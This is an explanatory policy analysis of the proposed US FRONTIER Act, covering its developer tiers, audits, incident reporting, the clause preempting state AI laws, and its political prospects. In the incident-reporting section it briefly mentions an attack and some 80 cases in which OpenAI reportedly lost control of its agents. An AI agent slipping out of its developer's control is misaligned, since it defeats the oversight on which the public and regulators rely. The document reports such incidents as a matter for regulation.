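On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States could still have enforced general laws and regulated what happened once a model was in use.

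In exchange, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish risk frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and undergo an outside audit every six months.

Trahan's office listed California's training-data law, AB 2013, among the laws the draft would displace, and said it would "federalize" the three frontier laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported the opposite, but the sponsor's account is better evidence of what the draft was meant to do.

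The technology trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, opposed its preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Their worry was reasonable because the line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. Suppose a state required chatbots to refuse to give children instructions for self-harm. The state would call this a rule on use, but a developer could argue that it was a rule on development because complying required retraining the model.

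The draft covered so many subjects that it might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package in July. The safety rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925). Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party.

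### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. Above that threshold, the bill sorts companies by revenue and AI development spending, counting affiliates and covering the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
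| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a public framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed organization |

The federal test would cover well-funded companies whose revenue is too low for the main duties in the state laws to apply. For example, a start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would be a large developer under the bill but is exempt from those state duties.

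The bill would create another gap. A company that earned $600 million last year, spent $700 million on AI over three years, and has trained a model above the compute threshold is a large frontier developer in all three states, but it would fall into the bill's lowest tier. If federal law also displaced the state laws, nobody could require that company to publish a framework.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the act's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, only Congress could extend the act to it.

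### Audits, reports and penalties

A large developer's framework would cover much the same topics as California requires, but the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The main weakness of the state laws is that companies have an incentive to promise little. Strict minimums would remove that incentive, but the bill lets the under secretary decide how strict they are.

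The yearly compliance audit closely follows Illinois's, but the bill expressly gives the auditor access to staff and computer systems, while Illinois's act mentions only materials.

Very large developers would also need a federally licensed *independent verification organization* (IVO). The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough. The bill defines mitigation as "acceptable" if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

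That goes well beyond checking paperwork, but the standard could be lenient toward valuable models. Suppose an IVO expected a model to bring $10 billion in benefits and saw a 1 percent chance of it causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage would be $1 billion, so the model would pass. An IVO that refused to trade deaths against profits this way might reach a different answer, and the bill does not specify how to compare them.

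All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The list of such incidents is wider than any of the three states' lists, and includes unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, and perhaps many of the 80 or so other times it lost control of its agents.

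Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited that attack in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, and said such incidents should not stay secret. The bill would still let them stay largely secret, because companies would report them in confidence. The under secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly summary that did not identify the companies.

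The maximum civil penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. California's law leaves open how violations are counted. The penalty would also apply to small frontier developers. The U.S. attorney general could also seek an injunction, which none of the state laws expressly allows.

State attorneys general who opted in could bring the same cases, which would give states a stronger set of remedies. If the U.S. attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait for the federal one.

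The bill's most drastic provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state frontier law includes. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

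The bill also lacks the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. It penalizes developers for false statements in transparency reports, registration statements, and the reports that very large developers send the under secretary after an IVO's assessment, but not for false statements elsewhere, such as in speeches or advertisements.

### Which state duties would fall

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

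- disclosure about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
- reporting of safety and security incidents to government.

Section 9(c), the savings clause, preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state's own use of AI. Rules on use lose this protection if they impose substantive duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing a model.

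The table applies the clause to the main state duties, on the assumption that it reaches laws already in force.

| State duty | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Falls | It discloses how a company manages catastrophic risk |
| Follow the published framework | Disputed | The clause covers disclosure, and this duty concerns conduct |
| Publish risk assessments at release | Falls | They disclose the results of tests for catastrophic risk |
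| Publish basic facts at release, such as supported languages | Disputed | The clause covers such facts only if they relate to catastrophic risk |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Falls | This is disclosure to a state |
| Report critical safety incidents | Falls | The clause names incident reporting |
| Hire an auditor (Illinois) | Falls | The clause names outside audits |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Disputed | A ban on lying does not require a company to disclose anything |
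| Register and pay fees (New York and Illinois) | Disputed | The clause mentions registration, but only in connection with outside verification |
| Respect whistleblower protections (California and Illinois) | Probably stands | The employee makes the disclosure, not the developer |

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could continue, because unfair competition and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business. The training-data law AB 2013 would probably survive too, since the summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk. The June draft would have preempted it. Utah could still require a child protection plan for chatbots, but it could not enact most of the other provisions of its failed bill, HB 286.

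#### What counts as "new"

The bill does not define "new", so it is unclear which state laws the clause would block. If "new" means obligations that states create after Congress acts, the clause would block only later laws, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would all remain in force. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal act, California's duty to publish a framework might survive because it duplicates the federal one, but any extra state requirement would be overridden.

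The sponsors wanted more than that. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at closely related state laws and names all three. A judge might give the summary some weight, but it is not part of the bill. Companies and states could spend years arguing over a word that the drafters could easily define or delete.

#### Too broad in one place, too narrow in another

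The incident-reporting area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no compute threshold. The clause could therefore block a state rule requiring the maker of a small diagnostic model to report injuries to patients, even though the federal act would impose no duty on that company. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned of this kind of overreach into patient and consumer safety.

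Yet the clause does not mention a plain ban on releasing dangerous models. Read literally, Section 9(b) would let New York bring back the ban in its original bill but forbid the state to ask for an incident report. The power to halt a model, which California's agencies have proposed, also seems to fall outside the three areas. A developer would argue that a state shutdown order obstructs the federal emergency system, so conflict preemption could defeat the order even if the clause did not. The result would be uncertain, even though the bill promises one clear standard.

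### Preemption first, federal duties later

Section 9 has no delayed starting date, but most federal duties do. ARI objected that the preemption would be immediate while the market for outside verification would take years to develop. If Congress had passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the timetable could have been:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Section 9 starts to displace state rules |
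| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for a federal system to receive incident reports, and for rules on licensing IVOs |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have published a framework and hired a compliance auditor |
| September 2028 | Very large developers must have hired an IVO, if the first license came in September 2027 |

State and federal governments might both be unable to require incident reports for up to six months, and frameworks for up to a year. Congress could avoid both gaps by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began.

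ARI also criticized the clause for having no *sunset*, or expiry date. The June draft had a three-year limit. The FRONTIER Act would displace fewer laws than that draft, but for much longer. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored Utah's bill, said of the draft's limit that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith.

### Trahan's revision

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would replace the clause with what she calls *floor preemption*, under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She has not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for *recursive self-improvement*, meaning the use of AI to develop more advanced AI while people do little of the work.

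Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when Politico reported on them, and Trahan may go ahead without him. He has reason to hesitate, because his office presented the bill in July as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, and a floor would give up most of that uniformity. Broadband Breakfast reports no public statement by him on the outline.

#### Which law is more protective?

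A federal floor requires a test for deciding which law is stricter, and a state law can be stricter than the federal one in some ways but weaker in others. Suppose a state requires an incident report within 24 hours and caps the total penalty for a late report at $100,000, while the federal act allows 72 hours but sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for each day of delay.

| When the company reports | Maximum state penalty | Maximum federal penalty |
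|---|---|---|
| After 2 days | $100,000 | None |
| After 5 days | $100,000 | $2 million |
| After 10 days | $100,000 | $7 million |

A judge comparing the two laws as a whole would have to guess how companies behave. If companies generally obey deadlines, the state law is better because it gives officials two more days to respond. The federal law is better if companies obey only when disobedience is expensive.

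Comparing state and federal rules one duty at a time is easier. A state's 24-hour deadline is stricter than the federal 72-hour deadline, so it would survive, and the federal penalty would still apply to anyone who missed the federal deadline. But this method works less well when a duty has several parts. California's reporting rule is clearly weaker than the bill's because it covers a narrower list of incidents and has a longer deadline. New York's rule also has a narrower list, but it has the same 72-hour deadline as the bill and allows a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Whether New York's rule is more protective depends on whether the penalty counts as part of the rule.

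Congress could avoid most of these comparisons by letting states add any requirement that a company can meet alongside the federal ones. In a similar proposal, EPIC's Alan Butler told the same panel as Fiefia that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law. A company could then meet every reporting deadline by reporting within 24 hours.

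A federal floor might still produce a fairly uniform system in practice, because the state laws already let states accept some federal standards in place of their own. The bill's compliance audit appears similar enough to Illinois's to meet that state's condition for a federal substitute. But companies would need the states' agreement and would still have to send New York copies of their incident reports.

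### The case for one national standard

Houchin argued in June that a patchwork of 50 state laws would make the country fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, told the panel that states could define AI products differently, that the cost of inconsistent rules falls hardest on small businesses, and that some services might withdraw from difficult states. He added that companies wanted a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake."

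These points apply more strongly to AI laws in general than to frontier laws, which cover few companies and share most of their wording. But the federal bill would add a different definition of a large developer. If the bill set only a floor for state laws, a company could be large under New York law but not under federal law, or the reverse, so Schruers's concern about definitions would apply even if the states changed nothing.

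The industry also argues that preemption would pay for itself, citing CCIA's estimate of $600 billion in savings. Most of those savings depend on state laws slowing AI adoption and on faster adoption raising productivity as much as CCIA assumes.

Trevor Wagener, the CCIA chief economist who produced the estimate, also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would leave most laws like these in place, because few concern catastrophic risk, audits of frontier developers or incident reports. Even if his estimate were right, the bill could therefore deliver only part of the estimated total.

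### The case for leaving states free

Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act is good evidence for his view. Its definition of catastrophic risk comes almost word for word from California, its compliance audit from Illinois, and its 72-hour deadline and ownership disclosures from New York. Congress was able to copy these provisions because states had tried them first, but a permanent ceiling would stop states from trying anything further in the same areas.

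One argument for overriding state laws is that a state's experiment in regulating frontier models affects companies and customers everywhere, so other states cannot opt out. This argument is persuasive against a ban on releasing models, but much less so against a requirement to send one state an incident report.

Other critics doubt that Congress would adequately replace the state laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said state lawmakers had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled on technology. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, said the June draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

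Haworth was right about the ceiling, but the July bill sets it fairly high. Its provisions on incident reporting, auditing, penalties and the power to stop a dangerous model are stronger than those in any current state law. Its weakness is its heavy reliance on one federal department. The under secretary would write the minimum standards, license the IVOs and decide when to raise the thresholds, and an administration that disliked the act could do all three badly. State attorneys general could sue over the act's fixed duties, but they could not supply minimum standards that the under secretary failed to write.

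The duties are less controversial than preemption. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees support for disclosure and outside audits among large developers and safety advocates. Congress could enact those duties without displacing any state law, but supporters of preemption would then lose the best concession they can offer in exchange for it.

### After the November elections

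In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record from that month, lists no action after the day the bill was introduced and referred to committee. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Unless Congress passes it before the term ends in early January, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

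The new Congress will be more favorable to Trahan's version. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

Trump would also have to sign it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies, and a floor would add such requirements while leaving stricter state laws in place. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats are 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Trump would need Democratic votes for a ceiling, and few Democrats seem likely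 to provide them now that the bill's own Democratic sponsor supports a floor instead.

This year's defense bill gives supporters of preemption one more chance before the majorities change. Lau and colleagues describe a push, backed by House leaders of both parties, to add export controls on AI chips to the bill. They mention no clause on state AI laws. Negotiators could still add one late, but getting it passed would be hard after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote and the failure of last year's attempt.

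The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January, and more states may pass similar ones. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Each new law would strengthen the industry's case for uniform rules and give Congress more state rules to override.
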